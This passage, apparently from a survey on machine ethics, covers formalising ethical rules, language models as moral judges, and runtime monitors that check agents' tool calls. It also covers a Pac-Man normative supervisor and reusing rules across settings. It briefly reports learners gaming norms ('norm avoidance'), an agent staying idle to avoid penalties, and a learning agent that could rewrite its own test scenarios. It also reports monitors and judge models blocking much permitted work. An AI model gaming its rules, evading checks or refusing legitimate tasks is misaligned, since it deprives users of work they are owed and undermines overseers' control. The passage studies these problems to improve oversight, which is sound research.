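| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 requirements from real software documents | First attempt: GPT 5.2, 83%; Claude Opus 4.5, 75% |
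| Bayat and colleagues | Descriptions of randomly generated temporal formulas | Claude Opus 4.7: 68–69%; GPT-5.5: 63–67% |

Translation into formal statements is largely no longer a bottleneck for short planning problems whose descriptions already follow the structure of the answer. Ethical rules are harder to translate. Newcomb and Ochoa found that permission, exclusion and user roles made translation substantially harder, and a rule such as "only nurses may pass on a patient's data" contains all three. Bayat and colleagues found that accuracy fell as formulas grew longer and nested more temporal operators. Their random formulas are probably stranger than the rules a hospital would write, so their 69% accuracy may underestimate performance on real rules.

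Some of the measured error also comes from the tests. Bayat and colleagues had people inspect the English descriptions that every model had failed on. The reviewers rewrote 29.3% of the benchmark's paraphrases, and average scores rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. When Rosa and colleagues added time limits and quantities to their planning problems, only 7% to 25% of the newer models' answers matched the reference exactly. Some of the other answers may also be correct, because a different encoding can be just as faithful. For TLA+, a language for specifying software systems, *TLA+-Bench* (2026) reports that the same set of outputs scores between 1.7% and 18.7%, depending on the definition of correctness.

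Automatic sanity checks catch few errors of meaning. The translator in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced valid syntax 93.7% of the time, and 86.2% of its outputs were also satisfiable and non-trivial, meaning that some runs obey them and some don't. Only 27.8% had the intended meaning, so at least two-thirds of the formulas that passed every check were wrong. The translator by Schön and colleagues can't produce invalid syntax, because it builds each formula from answers to multiple-choice questions. On instructions for a mining robot, it made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate fine-tuned language model they tested. They can still only estimate its accuracy. When it works from a fixed list of questions, it also can't express a requirement the list doesn't cover.

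A second language model is also an unreliable judge of translations. Rosa and colleagues' critic model agreed with their own judgments in 13 of 24 cases. It rejected 8 of 17 faithful translations and accepted 3 of 7 unfaithful ones. The benchmark in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) has to rely on such a judge for formulas about what coalitions of agents can force, because two correct translations may use different names for the same agents and facts, leaving no common formal model on which to compare them.

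Bayat and colleagues use a more reliable safeguard. A program with fixed grammar rules turns the formula back into English, and the user confirms or rejects that sentence. No language model writes the sentence, so a model can't gloss over a mistake in the formula. But the faulty consent rule would read roughly "the agent does not pass the data until the patient consents", which sounds right and still hides the mistake. To expose it, the program would have to spell out what "until" implies.

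A team translates a rule once and can spend an afternoon on it, but a running agent needs new labels for every situation it meets.

### Language models as moral judges

Language models can read a whole conversation and answer a question such as "is this manipulative?" without a definition. They can also raise considerations that nobody wrote a predicate for. In one scenario from *MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, students use AI chess tutors. GPT-5-mini noted the coaches' worry that the tutors might weaken critical thinking and connected it to the students' results in coming tournaments. A checker whose vocabulary covered only privacy, honesty and harm could not have recorded that.

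The benchmark contains 1,000 scenarios. For each one, experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria, such as a consideration that good reasoning should mention, and weighted them from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A response should score 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it meets every negative criterion and no positive one. With weights of +3, +2 and −3, a response that meets the first and third criteria would get 3 of 8 points, or 37.5. The printed formula doesn't match this description. It multiplies each weight by its own sign, so taken literally, a response would gain points for meeting a detrimental criterion.

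Scoring the reasoning instead of the conclusion suits dilemmas that have more than one defensible answer. To test this, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets of arguments scored almost the same (0.53 and 0.55). The language models, all from 2025, satisfied 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, 53% of those on identifying what matters and 48% of those on weighing considerations against one another. They often noticed things that a fixed list would leave out, but they missed about half of what the experts had listed.

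The benchmark also tested how well language models apply a stated criterion to a text, a task close to the labelling a checker needs. Two experts graded whether responses met each criterion, with an agreement of 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best language model reached an F1 score of 77 against one expert's labels. F1 accounts for both missed and false labels, so it is not the percentage of labels that were right. Because the experts sometimes disagreed, no labeller could have matched both of them every time.

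*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that earlier studies found language models mirror human preferences in clear cases but are uncertain, or exaggerate human biases, in complex ones. People build checkers largely to handle complex cases.

Language models can also be inconsistent. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that swapping the order of two options reversed a model's verdict in 14.3% of highly ambiguous cases. After training in which the model rewarded its own moral arguments, this fell to 6.6%. Its impartiality barely improved, however. In a second test, which described conflicts from each party's point of view, the model sided with the narrator in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after.

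Four carefully chosen examples in the prompt worked better than the training, cutting order reversals to 2.1% and siding with the narrator to 26.8%. With randomly chosen examples, reversals still fell to 4.3%, but siding with the narrator rose to 48.8%, which a test for order effects alone would not have detected.

Human moral judgments also shift with order and wording, and according to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), it is unsettled whether the effect is larger in language models. The study presents every pair of situations in both orders. A deployed judge could do the same with twice as many queries and report "undecided" when the answers differ. This would reveal order effects but not a bias toward the narrator, which would produce the same answer both times.

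A judge's answers to test questions may not predict what it does at work. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the same value conflicts both as multiple-choice questions and as tasks, and the models' priorities differed sharply between the two formats. Instructions don't fully control a judge's values either. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) assigned explicit ethical systems to a language model that adjudicates debates, and the choice of system influenced the outcome. But they point out that even if ethics had no weight in the scoring, the model would still have the values it absorbed in training.

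### Labels from a language model, verdicts from a program

A hybrid system divides the work between a language model and a logic program according to what each does better. The language model reads the situation and labels each action by answering narrow questions about it, and the logic program applies the rules to those labels. The same labels always produce the same verdict, and a reviewer can see which label decided it. If the language model labels each action separately, the order of the options can't influence the labels, but the wording of the situation still can.

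The weak point is that several labels must all be correct. The code that Drechsler and Plump print has six yes-or-no labels per action, for danger to life, serious harm, discrimination, autonomy, lying and privacy. If each label is independently correct with probability *p*, all six are correct with probability *p*⁶, and all twelve labels for two actions are correct with probability *p*¹².

However, not every wrong label changes the verdict. In the attacker case, the engine prefers the lie when the labels are correct. The last column gives the probability that labelling errors make it prefer the truth, calculated by comparing the two options on the strict property first and then on each priority in order.

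| Accuracy of each label | All 6 labels right for one action | All 12 right for two actions | Wrong preference in the attacker case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 28% | 20% |
| 95% | 74% | 54% | 12% |
| 99% | 94% | 89% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 0.3% |

A labeller that gets each label right 19 times out of 20 gets the complete description right barely more than half the time, and the engine reverses the correct preference in about one case in eight. Roughly two-fifths of those reversals happen because the labeller wrongly marks the lie as discriminatory. Non-discrimination is a strict property, so the engine then rejects the lie before looking at the danger to life. A false privacy label almost never matters, because privacy has the lowest priority of the six properties. An average over all labels would hide this difference, so engineers should measure accuracy for each label separately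 and put most of their effort into the labels for strict and high-priority properties.

Majority voting reduces labelling errors when the labellers make their mistakes independently. With three independent labellers that are each 95% accurate, the majority is right 99.3% of the time, and the chance of twelve correct labels rises from 54% to 92%. But three runs of one language model are not independent. If its labels favour the narrator, they will probably do so in all three runs, and the vote will only make the error look more certain. Labellers with different training, or an account from someone on the other side of the conflict, would help more.

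The hybrid also discards any consideration the language model identifies that is not on the list. If the model flags that the chess tutors may weaken the students' thinking, the program has no symbol for this risk and computes a verdict without it. A designer could add a label, "something important is missing from this list", and have the program return "undecided" whenever it applies. Drechsler and Plump suggest using language models earlier, to propose new formal properties that a tool checks for consistency and experts approve. The label could help here, since repeated reports of the same gap would show the experts which property to add.

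The labeller should also be able to answer "unclear". The program can then compute the verdict for every combination of answers to the unclear labels, which takes eight runs for three yes-or-no labels. If all eight verdicts agree, the unclear labels don't affect the result. In the attacker case, it makes no difference whether the lie also violates the attacker's autonomy, because the danger to life decides the comparison first. If the unclear label is whether telling the truth would endanger anyone, the verdicts differ, and the program can report that somebody has to answer that question.

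## Checking agents while they act

A proof made before deployment covers one program and one model of its surroundings. Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, describes two cases where such a proof is not enough. An agent that learns may form objectives and plans that its designers never examined. In an open multi-agent system, agents can join and leave at any time, so nobody can model the whole group beforehand. Agents that run on language models add a third case, because they make up plans as they go, so there is no fixed list of plans to search.

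A runtime monitor avoids these problems by checking only what the agent actually proposes to do.

### How a monitor decides

While an agent runs, a monitor repeatedly observes what has happened, updates its record of each rule's status and checks the agent's next action against that record. It then allows the action, issues a warning, blocks the action or substitutes another. Suppose Ana agrees at nine o'clock to let a clinic have her file, then withdraws her consent at noon. The monitor would allow a hospital agent to send the clinic her file at eleven but would block the same transfer at one.

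An agent that has not yet fulfilled a rule has not necessarily broken it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) therefore uses four verdicts on the record so far. A rule may hold whatever happens next, hold for now, fail for now, or fail whatever happens next. Only the last verdict justifies a block. If the care robot has detected a fall but has not yet placed a call, the fall rule fails only for now.

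Duties to act are harder to enforce than prohibitions. A monitor can block everything else the care robot tries to do, and the robot may still not call for help. The monitor might have to place the call itself, and it would have to start early enough. In the faulty design described at the start, the robot needed two minutes to get the person's assent and place the call, so a monitor that stepped in after minute two would miss the four-minute limit. If a duty has no deadline, an unfinished record can't show a violation, because the agent may still act later. The system built by Xiao and colleagues reminds the agent of any such unmet duty when the session ends, and records a violation if the agent still does nothing.

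A monitor also cannot judge actions that the agent has not yet chosen. Like the robot governor that looked only one action ahead, it may allow a step after which every available action is forbidden. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car on a road that runs through private property. The monitor stops the car at the boundary, and it has to turn back, although it could have taken a permitted route from the start.

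### Agents that check themselves

Costantini puts the check inside the agent, which is a logic program. Before the program carries out an action, it looks for higher-level rules about that action. In slightly simplified notation, two such rules are:

```
solve(execute(Act))     :- context(C), role(R),
                           allowed(C,R,Act), ethical(C,R,Act).
solve_not(execute(Act)) :- context(C), ethical_exception(C,Act).
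```

The action goes ahead only if the first rule succeeds and the second does not. The verdict can depend on the context and the agent's role. In Costantini's example, a player may shoot an enemy in a video game unless small children are watching. A citizen who meets a real criminal may shout or call the police, and a police officer may shoot in extreme cases. The designer can define "ethical", or the agent can learn the definition from cases that people have labelled.

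A second mechanism covers periods of time. A constraint can require that something be true at some point between moments *m* and *n*, throughout that period, or never during it. The designer can specify which events trigger the check and what repair follows a violation, such as replacing one of the agent's software components. The designer also chooses how often the agent tests each constraint. Less frequent tests take less computing, but a violation may go unnoticed for longer.

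An internal check has access to the agent's goals and plans as well as its outward actions, but whatever corrupts the agent may also corrupt the check. If the agent learns a bad definition of "ethical", it will approve its own bad conduct. An external monitor with its own copy of the rules does not have this weakness.

### Pac-Man with ethical rules

In 2021, Neufeld and others introduced the normative supervisor, an external monitor for learning agents, and tested it on the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man collects pellets and avoids ghosts, but after eating a power pellet, he can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. "Vegan" rules forbid eating ghosts, so the agent has to give up points to comply.

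In Neufeld's later version, the ban on eating ghosts follows from more general statements. Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a ghost counts as eating a person. At every step, the supervisor translates the rules and the state of the game into defeasible deontic logic, and a theorem prover derives which moves the rules forbid. The supervisor removes those moves, and the agent picks the best remaining move. If every move breaks a rule, the supervisor scores each one by how much of the rule set it violates and allows only those that violate the least.

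Neufeld also used the supervisor during training. The learner received a penalty whenever it chose a move that the prover found to be forbidden. The table compares this norm-trained agent with an ordinary one that learned only to score points. Each row covers 1,000 games.

| Maze | Agent | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
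| Small, one ghost | Ordinary | No | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| Small, one ghost | Ordinary | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Small, one ghost | Norm-trained | No | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| Small, one ghost | Norm-trained | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |
| Large, two ghosts | Ordinary | No | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1,669 |
| Large, two ghosts | Ordinary | Yes | 91.1% | 1,216 | 43 |
| Large, two ghosts | Norm-trained | No | 91.9% | 1,228 | 34 |
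| Large, two ghosts | Norm-trained | Yes | 90.4% | 1,204 | 21 |

In the small maze, the supervisor stopped the ordinary agent from eating ghosts but made it play badly, because the agent had learned a strategy for a game in which it could eat ghosts and the supervisor then blocked some of its moves. The norm-trained agent with a supervisor did better than any other. Its only violation was accidental, when Pac-Man ate the power pellet just as he ran into the ghost.

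The supervisor hurt performance much less in the large maze. The ordinary agent's score fell by 330 points, about 325 of which were the reward for ghosts it no longer ate, at 200 points each. It still ate 43 ghosts, presumably because two ghosts sometimes trapped it and left no permitted move. The norm-trained agent learned to avoid some of these traps, which a supervisor that considers only the next move cannot do.

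Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which strategies count as ethical. If the penalty doubles, every strategy's expected total penalty also doubles, so their order stays the same. But in the large maze, one training method, which put avoiding penalties strictly before scoring points, produced a Pac-Man that stayed at its starting point, where it had no chance of breaking a rule. Inaction may be the safest choice for an agent that gives prohibitions absolute priority and has no duty to do anything.

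The penalties are also the same for more and less serious violations. Neufeld's analysis of contrary-to-duty obligations implies that a hospital agent would receive the same penalty for an encrypted leak as for an unencrypted one, so it would have no reason to encrypt.

When the rules change, a supervisor can adapt faster than a trained agent. Neufeld added a permission to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. With the supervisor, the ordinary agent ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones in 1,000 games. The norm-trained agent still avoided both, even though its training included the new permission. Its description of the game counted nearby ghosts but didn't record their colour. After Neufeld added colour to the description, that agent ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones.

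### The answer set version

Hatschka and colleagues rebuilt the supervisor as an answer set program with weak constraints and compared it with the original in the large maze. They also tried "vegetarian" rules, which protect only the blue ghost, and a "weak vegan" set. Under the weak vegan rules, Pac-Man must not eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange ghost unless Pac-Man has already eaten a ghost, and must pause for one move after eating any ghost.

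| Rules | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per 1,000 games | Orange ghosts per 1,000 games | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Original | 90.7% | 1,210 | 23 | 20 | 10.1 s |
| Vegan | Answer set | 91.2% | 1,217 | 13 | 18 | 6.7 s |
| Vegetarian | Original | 94.0% | 1,414 | 10 | 790 (permitted) | 9.8 s |
| Vegetarian | Answer set | 90.6% | 1,366 | 1 | 788 (permitted) | 6.5 s |
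| Weak vegan | Answer set | 89.9% | 1,204 | 2 | 43 | 6.7 s |

The answer set version took about a third less time. The times appear to be per game, and Hatschka and colleagues did not time an unsupervised agent, so the delay either supervisor adds is unknown. The difference between 43 violations and 31 under the vegan rules is small enough to be chance. The drop from ten to one under the vegetarian rules is more convincing, but this agent also won fewer games. Hatschka and colleagues think it probably lost games rather than eat a protected ghost.

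Their program handles forced violations differently from the original. It forbids every move that could lead to eating a protected ghost, but a further constraint rules out any answer that forbids all five options (four directions and stopping). When every option is risky, the solver must drop the prohibition with the lowest penalty. Under the weak vegan rules, protecting the blue ghost has the highest priority, and Pac-Man ate far more orange ghosts than blue ones. Some of the orange ghosts were permitted, because the ban on eating them ends once Pac-Man has eaten a ghost.

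### A full pipeline for learning agents

All these experiments start from rules and exceptions that an expert wrote by hand. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* criticises Neufeld's method for depending on this expert input and for handling conflicts between rules only to a limited extent. The thesis proposes a pipeline called π-NoCCHIO that begins earlier, with data about how people behave.

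The user supplies the basic norms, and an algorithm called ARIA extracts their exceptions from the data as a graph of arguments. Each stakeholder, such as the user, the manufacturer or the police, can have different arguments about whether a norm applies in a given situation. A symbolic program resolves these arguments and reports any violation to the learner as a signal separate from its task reward. In the AJAR framework, by contrast, a single reward let an agent make up for a violation by doing its task well. The test environment is a simulated taxi with norms against speeding and against stopping on the road.

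The thesis also describes a problem it calls norm avoidance, in which a learner games the norms instead of following their purpose. Under the weak vegan rules, for example, the first ghost Pac-Man eats lifts the ban on orange ghosts, so a learner might accept one violation to gain a permission. The thesis tests ways to limit norm avoidance in small, purpose-built environments and leaves formal guarantees for the whole pipeline to future work.

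### Language-model agents under formal rules

A language-model agent acts by making tool calls, which are requests for another program to do something, such as look up an order or issue a refund. A monitor can check each call against the rules before the call runs.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of an agent's tool calls and the data in them. For example, a shop's agent must confirm a customer's identity before it looks up an order, and the order must belong to that customer. Agent-C adds each proposed call to the record of earlier calls and uses a solver to check whether the resulting record is consistent with the rules. If it isn't, the language model has to generate a different call. The paper's example rule accepts only identification by email, although the shop's policy also allows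 name and postcode. Used alone, the rule would wrongly block customers who identify themselves by name and postcode, and no solver could detect that error from the formula.

ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues, uses contracts as its rules. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about its conduct. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. The monitor stores what remains to be fulfilled under each contract and updates this after every event, so checks don't slow down as the record grows. If a call would break a contract, the monitor can block it, redirect the agent to a safe alternative or escalate to a person. It also sends the agent an explanation of the decision.

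Separating assumptions from guarantees could be useful for checking groups. In the overloaded circuit described earlier, each charging robot could guarantee to draw at most 2 kilowatts, assuming that the others together draw at most 8. If six robots each draw 2 kilowatts, they all keep their guarantees, but every robot's assumption fails because the other five draw 10. The monitor would still find no robot at fault, but unlike a check of the individual limits, it would report a problem.

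*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks agents that use skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and tools with written limits on their use. A language model translates these limits into formal statements, and a solver tests them against the whole record. In one run, an agent processing video for a self-driving car estimated the camera's motion and used the estimate without validating it. Each call was acceptable on its own, but VIGIL found the violation because it tracks individual values and so could check whether an earlier step had validated that particular estimate.

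*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a monitor with a proof. Before the agent acts, it writes a plan, and a verifier tests whether every path through the plan obeys the rules and whether the plan can get stuck. One plan for cancelling a flight booking checked that the customer had booked within the last 24 hours, but not whether any of the flights had already departed. The verifier rejected it before the agent made any calls. A monitor then checks each call as the agent carries out the plan, since the agent may depart from it. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to find another way to finish.

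| System | Test domain | Rule compliance | Tasks completed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues | 115 retail and 50 airline tasks | 100% (without it, 93% for retail and 70% for airline) | 80% for retail and 44% for airline (without it, 77% and 42%) | 480 s per task instead of 333 s |
| ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues | 280 tasks in seven services, including banking and healthcare | 98% of forbidden requests refused (without it, 32%) | 90% of permitted tasks (without it, 91%) | 0.135 s added to about 2 s per task |
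| VIGIL, Li and colleagues | 152 recorded runs on office, operations and engineering tasks | Detected 69 of 72 violating runs, with 8 false alarms in 80 others | Not measured | 4.38 s per run, including 0.27 s for the check itself |
| Soteria, He and colleagues | 207 tool-use tasks, with four language models | 100% (other methods, at most 93%) | On average 1.7 times the rate of the best other method | Planning and proof come before the first action |

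The Agent-C percentages are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its times are for a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

A monitor that blocks every rule-breaking call will reach 100% compliance by design, so a perfect score shows that the software works but not that the rules are right. VIGIL's result is more informative because people labelled the runs independently of its rules. Its false alarms came from translation errors. For example, a limit on *bulk* calendar changes lost the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged a single rescheduled event. The violations it missed involved steps that were not in the record.

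Nearly half of VIGIL's test runs contained a violation. If only 5% did, the same error rates would produce about 48 correct alarms and 95 false ones per 1,000 runs. In a separate study of 216 runs with published skills, 34 of VIGIL's 44 alarms were correct.

The delays depend mostly on how much work each system has to do while the agent is acting. ContrAgent prepares its contracts beforehand and only updates them during the run. VIGIL spends over 90% of its time on translation, but a deployment could translate each skill once and store the result. Agent-C's extra 147 seconds may not matter much when spread over a long conversation about a refund. But its solver can run for up to two minutes before it times out on a query, which is half the time the fall rule allows for an emergency call.

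### Blocked actions and completed tasks

Dantas and colleagues warn, based on a single study, that a monitor can block most forbidden actions while agents still complete few tasks both correctly and within the rules. If Agent-C can't obtain a permitted call after several attempts, it substitutes one that does nothing. Such a call always complies with the rules, so an agent that made only these calls would comply fully without completing any task. Evaluations therefore need to report completed tasks as well as compliance.

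An agent can refuse nearly all forbidden requests and still fail to complete most permitted tasks. When Xiao and colleagues had a second language model judge every call, the agent refused 98% of forbidden requests, the same rate as under the contracts, but completed only 24% of permitted tasks. When they put the rules in the agent's instructions instead, it refused 94% of forbidden requests and completed 64% of permitted tasks. With ten or more constraints, the completion rate for this method fell to 18%, whereas under the contracts it was at least 77% regardless of the number of constraints.

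Blocks can still stop legitimate work. In the healthcare tasks, completion fell from 90% to 83% under the contracts because the agent did not try again after a block, although it could have. Soteria's plans give the agent something to do next. Agents using Soteria completed between 4.7 and 43.9 percentage points more tasks than with the best alternative, which suggests that much of the loss in completed tasks under monitoring comes from poor recovery rather than from the rules themselves.

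Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also obeyed the rules. The unrestricted agent therefore got no credit for tasks it finished by breaking a rule, which may account for some of Agent-C's improvement. The monitor helped weaker models most. Qwen3-32B went from completing 26% of retail tasks to 53%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained only four percentage points.

The choice of rules can also distort such figures. Xiao and colleagues used their contracts to evaluate recorded customer-service conversations and found no task that Claude 3.7 completed in all four attempts without a violation. But nearly all its successful runs broke the same rule, which forbids messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. A count that treats breaking that rule the same as disclosing someone's records is a poor measure of how well an agent behaves.

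### From company policy to ethics

Most of the rules in these tests are business or safety policies, such as identity checks, refund limits and conditions for cancelling a booking. Some protect people's privacy or money, but the researchers did not set out to test ethical principles.

The form of the rules carries over well. "Confirm the customer's identity before opening the order" has the same structure as "obtain consent before passing on the data". With ◇⁻ for "at some earlier point", a first attempt at the hospital's rule is:

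□ (Pass → ◇⁻ Consent)

This formula would still permit a transfer after Ana withdrew her consent, because she consented earlier. It would also accept another patient's consent. Agent-C can express the corrected rule, since its language supports looking up the current consent record for the patient and recipient.

The moral labels that ethical rules need are harder to supply, because logs of tool calls don't contain them. Many ethical violations occur in what an agent says, without any tool call. Xiao and colleagues tested their contracts on recordings of unsafe behaviour and missed about 13% of the unsafe runs. The missed runs were unsafe because of their meaning, not because of a forbidden step. To catch such cases, a monitor would need a language model to label each reply first.

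A company's agent can also usually refuse a request. If the rules permit no refund, the agent declines and the customer complains or asks for a manager. A care robot beside a fallen person would cause harm by doing nothing, so a monitor that only blocks actions is not enough. When all the robot's options break a rule, it needs to choose the least bad one, much as the Pac-Man supervisor does, and someone has to decide beforehand which violations are worse.

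## Reusing rules and checks in new settings

A company that has checked one care robot will want to use the same rules and proofs in the next home, or in a different robot, but Nallur found that no machine-ethics system in his survey was robust enough across several kinds of situation. He would like a machine to adjust its confidence in different ethical theories when the context changes, while staying consistent within each context. Engineers can also keep the same ethical theory and change another part of the system.

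| Part | What usually happens in a new setting |
|---|---|
| Reasoning engine | It stays the same |
| Priorities | People change a few numbers or rankings |
| Rules | People keep the general ones and add local ones |
| Model of the situation | People rebuild much of it |
| Proof | The checker has to run again |

### Why the engine travels best and the model worst

The engine is the most reusable part because it contains no facts about the setting. Drechsler and Plump's engine compares labels without defining truth or privacy, so the same program can run in a hospital or a bank.

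Priorities are almost as easy to adapt. In the emergency example, avoiding serious harm (priority 90) outweighs privacy (40). A hospital that raised privacy to 95 would get the opposite verdict from the same program. The hospital would also have to review earlier verdicts, but only where the options differ on privacy and neither a strict property nor danger to life decides the case.

Rules take more work to reuse. Calinescu and colleagues point out that a value such as human dignity has to be translated into requirements separately for a dressing robot, a self-driving car and a medical diagnosis system. They suggest shared repositories of requirements for each class of application, so that a team building a second dressing robot could start from existing requirements.

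The model is the least reusable part because it consists mostly of facts about one place. The smart-home model described earlier assumes that people leave if the house attempts an evacuation and they can see the way out. That assumption is false in a care home whose residents can't walk, but the engine would still calculate that everyone gets out. Someone who knows the building has to correct the model.

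A change to any of these parts can invalidate a proof, but the property it established often still makes sense, and a checker can test it again automatically. Rechecking may therefore take only computing time, whereas people have to spend time building a new model.

The share of human hours that reuse saves would be a better measure of reusability than the share of parts a team keeps. The core of Drechsler and Plump's engine is about 20 lines of C, so keeping it saves little. Keeping a tested rule set saves much more, because people's time was by far the largest cost in Feng and colleagues' nine cases.

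### Adapting a base set of rules

Self-driving cars need different rules in different countries, but many rules are the same everywhere. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that nuTonomy used for its cars. Each rule measures how badly a possible outcome violates it, and a rulebook ranks the rules but may leave some pairs unranked. A designer can write one base rulebook and refine it for each country.

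In one example, a car has four possible paths near an obstacle. Path *a* is blocked, path *b* stays in the lane but passes too close to the obstacle, and paths *c* and *d* leave the lane, with *d* the longer of the two. The base rulebook ranks avoiding a blocked path highest and taking a short route lowest, but doesn't rank lane keeping against clearance from obstacles. Path *a* therefore comes last and *c* ranks above *d*, but *b* isn't ranked against *c* or *d*. A country can rank lane keeping against clearance and still keep every preference in the base rulebook. Putting lane keeping above clearance gives the order *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, and the reverse gives *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*.

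Censi and colleagues prove that such refinements always preserve the earlier strict preferences. Adding a new rule is guaranteed to preserve them only if it ranks below all the others. This restriction is serious because one of their examples of a local rule is which side of the road to drive on. If a designer ranked that rule below the preference for short routes, the car would drive on the wrong side to save a few metres. The designer could instead leave route length out of the base rulebook and add it last, after the local rules.

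### Contexts in Juno

A single agent may also need different values at different times. The governor that Dennis and colleagues built for robots near a hole could not support this, because it assigned an outcome the same severity in all circumstances. Juno, the system behind the smart home, does so with context specifications, which are pairs ⟨φ, *f*⟩ where φ is a formula that is true in the context and *f* is a function that updates the ethical model.

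Dennis and colleagues introduce the idea with a home that checks its lights every ten minutes. It switches a light off if the utilities of doing so add up to more than zero. Saving electricity always has a utility of 1. Poor visibility has a utility of −10 during the day and evening and 0 at night, when people are asleep.

| Context | Utility of light off | Utility of poor visibility | Does switching off cause poor visibility? | Total | Decision |
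|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 | −10 | No | 1 | Switch off |
| Evening | 1 | −10 | Yes | −9 | Leave on |
| Night | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 | Switch off |

Day and evening have the same utilities, and the decisions differ only because of a fact about daylight. Evening and night have the same facts but different utilities. Keeping facts and utilities separate helps with reuse, because a family with different sleeping habits can change the night utilities without changing the facts about light.

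In the full system, an update can change utilities and how things affect people. It can also add goals and facts but can't remove them, so Juno returns to a default model in every cycle before applying the updates for the current contexts. For example, the day context adds the fact that people can see, which would otherwise remain in the model after dark.

An update also can't change the mechanisms, the formulas for what causes what. Juno therefore lets one home change its values through the day, but someone would still have to rewrite the evacuation formula to move Juno to the care home.

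### When two contexts apply at once

A fire can start at night, so several updates may apply at once. Two context specifications are consistent if their formulas can't both be true, or if their updates agree wherever they overlap. Two updates agree on utilities if *u*(*c*) = *u*′(*c*) for every consequence *c* to which both assign a value. The same condition applies to effects on people. If all pairs are consistent, Juno can apply the updates in any order and get the same utilities and effects.

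Two of Dennis and colleagues' examples show how reuse can break this condition. In one, being able to see has a utility of 0 in the context "night", while in the smart-home case study it has a positive utility in the context "night and awake". Each works in its own example, but if a designer used both in one home, being able to see would have two different utilities whenever someone was awake at night. Narrowing the first context to "night and not awake" would fix this.

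The condition only compares values that two updates both set. It can't show whether the combined model leads to a good decision.

### Two theories in one smart home

The case study applies two ethical theories to the same home. The home can turn on lights, turn on a games console, or evacuate everyone. Children are quiet when they play on the console. A parent may want quiet to watch television or to wrap Christmas presents. In the model, the children benefit from the presents but not from the parent watching television.

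If the children are noisy, the utilitarian agent turns on the console for either purpose, unless there is a fire.

The Kantian agent follows Kant's ban on using people merely as means. In the model, a person is a means if an action affects them, for better or worse, on the way to its goal. The action is permissible only if the goal itself benefits that person. The agent therefore turns on the console so that a parent can wrap presents, but not so that a parent can watch television. Turning it on for television is impermissible even in the evening, when playing games counts as good for the children, because their enjoyment is not the goal.

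The Kantian principle only rules actions out. On a quiet evening, it permits evacuating the house instead of turning on the lights. Dennis and colleagues therefore use the utilitarian reasoner to choose among the actions that the Kantian one permits.

They then tested both agents against one safety property, with B for "the agent believes" and D for "the agent attempts":

□ (B fire → ◇ D evacuate)

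The model checker proved that whenever either agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. The checker varied which contexts were active and the order in which they changed, and the property held in every sequence. The proof does not show that the evacuation succeeds or that the agent attempts it by any deadline. The result also depends on the agent's ethical theory, since the double-effect reasoner in a similar home failed to evacuate.

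### Checking again after a change

Users will want to change the values in their own homes. Dennis and colleagues consider trial and error acceptable for some changes, such as a new attitude to screen time, but not where safety is involved. A home may also have to meet legal or social requirements, whatever its owner prefers. A fixed property such as the evacuation rule can protect these requirements while users change the contexts.

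Suppose that in a simple version of the model, being safe has a value of 50 and being awake at night has a value of −1. A light sleeper changes the second value to −60 to stop the house from disturbing anyone. If an evacuation wakes people, its total in a night-time fire is 50 − 60 = −10, while doing nothing scores 0, so the utilitarian agent lets everyone sleep. The Kantian agent may do the same, because it uses these utilities to choose among permissible actions. The consistency condition doesn't detect the problem, because the fire context sets no value for being awake.

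A model checker would return a counterexample in which night falls, a fire starts and the house does nothing. This is much more useful to the light sleeper than a bare report that the property failed, because it identifies the situation that the change affected by accident. Most people can judge that situation without understanding utilities.

The counterexample also helps with the repair. If the light sleeper sets the cost of being awake to 0 in the fire context, that context becomes inconsistent with the night context, which also sets the cost. Limiting the higher cost to nights without a fire solves both problems. The checker then has to run again.

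Dennis and Fisher suggest extending this to agents that learn their users' values. Such an agent could store what it learns as explicit rules, test them against standard scenarios while it runs, and report any preference that conflicts with standard ethics. The scenarios would have to stay outside the agent's control, because otherwise it could learn to change them along with the values.

### One set of policies for four frameworks

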